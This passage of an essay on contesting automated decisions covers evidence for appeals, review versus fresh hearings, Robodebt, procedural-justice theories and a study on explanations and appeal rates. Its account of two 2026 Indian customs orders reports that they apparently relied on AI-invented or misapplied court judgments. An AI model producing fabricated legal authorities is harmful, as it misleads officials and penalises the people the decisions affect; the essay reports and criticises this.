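Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision. The simplest is a factual error that changes the outcome. A rejected loan applicant, for example, shows that the lender has the wrong income for her, and the lender runs the model again with the right one. If the answer changes, the lender can't stand by its refusal without casting doubt on its own model. The applicant needs to see her data and have someone rerun the decision, but she doesn't need to understand the model. Huang and Grote agree that a counterfactual is a roundabout way of finding such errors. A woman whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly might notice the mistake if she happened to learn the right threshold, but it would be much easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

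People may also have relevant evidence that the system never considered. If a program flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her notes and early drafts. Huang and Grote give a medical example, in which a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. The explanation helps him identify the assumption he has to challenge, but he can challenge it only if he knows a fair amount about iron.

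The third kind of evidence, disagreement between equally good models, is more doubtful. Anyone who trains a model makes choices that the data do not settle, such as which random numbers to start from. Suppose a lender makes these choices in 100 reasonable ways, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she should not, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

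But the lender has already picked its model, and that model refused her, as most of the others would have. The models' disagreement shows that her case is close, which is a good reason for a person to review it, but it does not show that the refusal was a mistake. Agreement would not be very reassuring either, because a hundred models trained on the hospital network's records might all have learned to mark patients down for attending the small clinic.

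Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang and Grote, would let people try a limited number of alternative inputs. The kidney patient could ask where she would have ranked with a different age, postcode or clinic. This makes it harder for the network to choose a convenient explanation for her, and she can use what she knows about her own life. But each answer reveals a little about the model, and possibly about the people in its training data, so the network would have to limit her questions, and she might use them all without thinking to ask about her clinic.

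Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache. The patient knows her own habits but may not realise which ones matter. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their questions, and they accept that this would make counterfactual explanations much more expensive than their supporters had hoped.

### Reviewing the reasons or deciding again

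Once the patient has appealed, the appeal body can examine the reasons for the first decision, or it can ignore them and decide the case afresh.

In a review of reasons, the reviewer checks whether the stated grounds are true, relevant and sufficient. This can be quick, since the reviewer works from a file, but without reasons there is almost nothing to review. A fresh hearing avoids this problem, because a panel of doctors with its own standard does not need to know why the system ranked anyone as it did. This is probably the best argument against the claim that people can appeal only against decisions they understand.

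However, fresh hearings take more work. Someone has to gather the evidence again, and when several people want the same kidney, the panel has to reconsider all of them, not just the one who complained. If everyone got a fresh hearing, the network would save little by using AI. If people have to ask for one, they need some reason to think it would be worth the trouble.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people could challenge a debt before a tribunal that decided the matter afresh. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging income did not prove that a person owed money. The government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions of this kind, so other people with the same grounds could not learn about the rulings. Fresh hearings worked for the few who asked for them, but the scheme ran for another two years.

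Two Indian customs cases from 2026 show what a review of reasons can do when people can check them. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Datta (2026), writing for India's Supreme Court, set aside a penalty of more than four billion rupees on a man whom customs had accused of passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. The man's lawyers said that AI had invented some of the authorities in the customs order. The judges looked them up and found that some did not exist and that others did not support the points the order cited them for. They did not consider whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds. Under an earlier ruling by the same court, a decision that relies on invented precedents is void even if they did not affect the result. The review of reasons led to the other kind of appeal, because the judges sent the case to a different officer to decide afresh.

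On 30 October 2026 the Bombay High Court quashed a customs order against the company Quanta Logistics, which had been unable to find two of the Supreme Court judgments the order cited. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the company blamed AI and relied on the diamond case. Customs never supplied copies of the judgments. It agreed that the court could quash the order, so the court did not have to establish whether the judgments existed or whether an official had used AI. Customs has to decide the matter again, and Quanta may still lose.

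Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* points out that Quanta could investigate the order only because court judgments are public. If the order had relied on an unexplained risk score, the company would have had nothing to look up. It would have needed customs to keep the data behind the score, and an official with the authority to rerun the score. Loomis and the Houston teachers were in roughly this position.

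An official might conclude that it is safer to cite nothing, because a vague order is harder to overturn than a detailed one with a mistake in it. This makes a duty to give reasons more important, but somebody outside the institution must also be able to test those reasons.

### What is the point of letting people contest a decision?

Judges now use AI to summarise case files, assess defendants and draft verdicts. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask what people involved in a court case need to know about such systems. They think this depends on why it matters that people can contest decisions, and they compare four theories of why it does.

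On an economic view, a court should keep down the combined cost of its mistakes and procedures. Explanations are worth giving when they save more by preventing errors than they cost to produce, which may not be true for parking fines. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought instead that people have a moral right to win if the law is on their side, even when society would gain more if they lost. This right does not entitle them to the most accurate procedure possible, but an explanation should help them find mistakes in their own case.

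The other two theories hold that being able to take part matters even if it doesn't change the result. The dignity theory is that a court should treat people as rational agents by giving them reasons they can argue with. The relational theory is about whether courts treat people as equals, listen to them and show concern for them. It takes more account than the dignity theory of what real people can manage, since many have little money, time or technical knowledge.

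Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that all four theories support explanations of the particular case over general descriptions of the system. The theories differ on whether the explanation must be faithful. An explanation meant to help people find errors must be, because they cannot correct a mistake that it leaves out. A plausible account might be enough to let people take part, as it is when the judge is human.

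Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a person could receive a polite, readable explanation, make her case and go home feeling respected while the system kept making the same mistake. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". Their proposal starts from the relational view and adds that people must have an effective chance to correct errors, so explanations should be specific, faithful and usable without expert help. They would accept some loss of accuracy to get such explanations, and hope that successful challenges would make up for it.

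The argument depends mostly on that addition, which comes from outcome-based theories. The relational view adds a reason to ask who bears the burden of appealing. A large company accused of fraud can hire experts to study an explanation, but a person whose benefits have stopped usually cannot. As in the earlier comparison between an opaque and an intelligible system, whether appeals make up for the lost accuracy depends on how many of the people with good grounds to appeal do so.

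### When explanations lead to fewer appeals

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study of how explanations affect people who lose in court. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI and ruled against them. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All participants answered on seven-point scales.

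| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Both kinds of explanation made people more trusting and less inclined to appeal, although their average intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which fits the relational theory well. The researchers conclude that explaining how courts use AI can strengthen trust and make rulings seem more legitimate.

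Whether a lower intention to appeal is good depends on whether the rulings were right. An explanation can save someone time and money by helping her see that she has no case, but it harms her if it persuades her to give up a good one. The reported results cannot separate these effects because they compare people by the explanation they received, not by whether their ruling was sound. A general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation, even though it gives people little help in judging whether their own ruling was right. People who only imagine a case also have no payslips or medical records to compare with the explanation.

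The number of appeals is a poor measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agency turns down 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a fresh hearing costs £500 and always reaches the right answer. Without explanations, a fifth of those wrongly turned down appeal, and so do a fifth of those rightly turned down.

| | Appeals | Wrong decisions corrected | Cost per correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
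| No explanation | 200 | 10 | £10,000 |
| An explanation that helps people recognise mistakes | 100 | 40 | £1,250 |
| An explanation that only reassures people | 100 | 5 | £10,000 |

Both explanations halve the number of appeals, so the agency holds fewer hearings and receives fewer complaints. It might be equally pleased with either, but one explanation quadruples the number of mistakes the agency corrects, while the other halves it.

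Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that legal legitimacy depends both on decisions being correct by the relevant standards and on the public accepting them because it trusts the courts. The Dublin experiment measured only something like acceptance. To study correctness too, researchers could give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake that a careful reader could find, and separately vary whether the explanation was accurate. A good explanation would make participants less likely to appeal a sound ruling and more likely to appeal a mistaken one.
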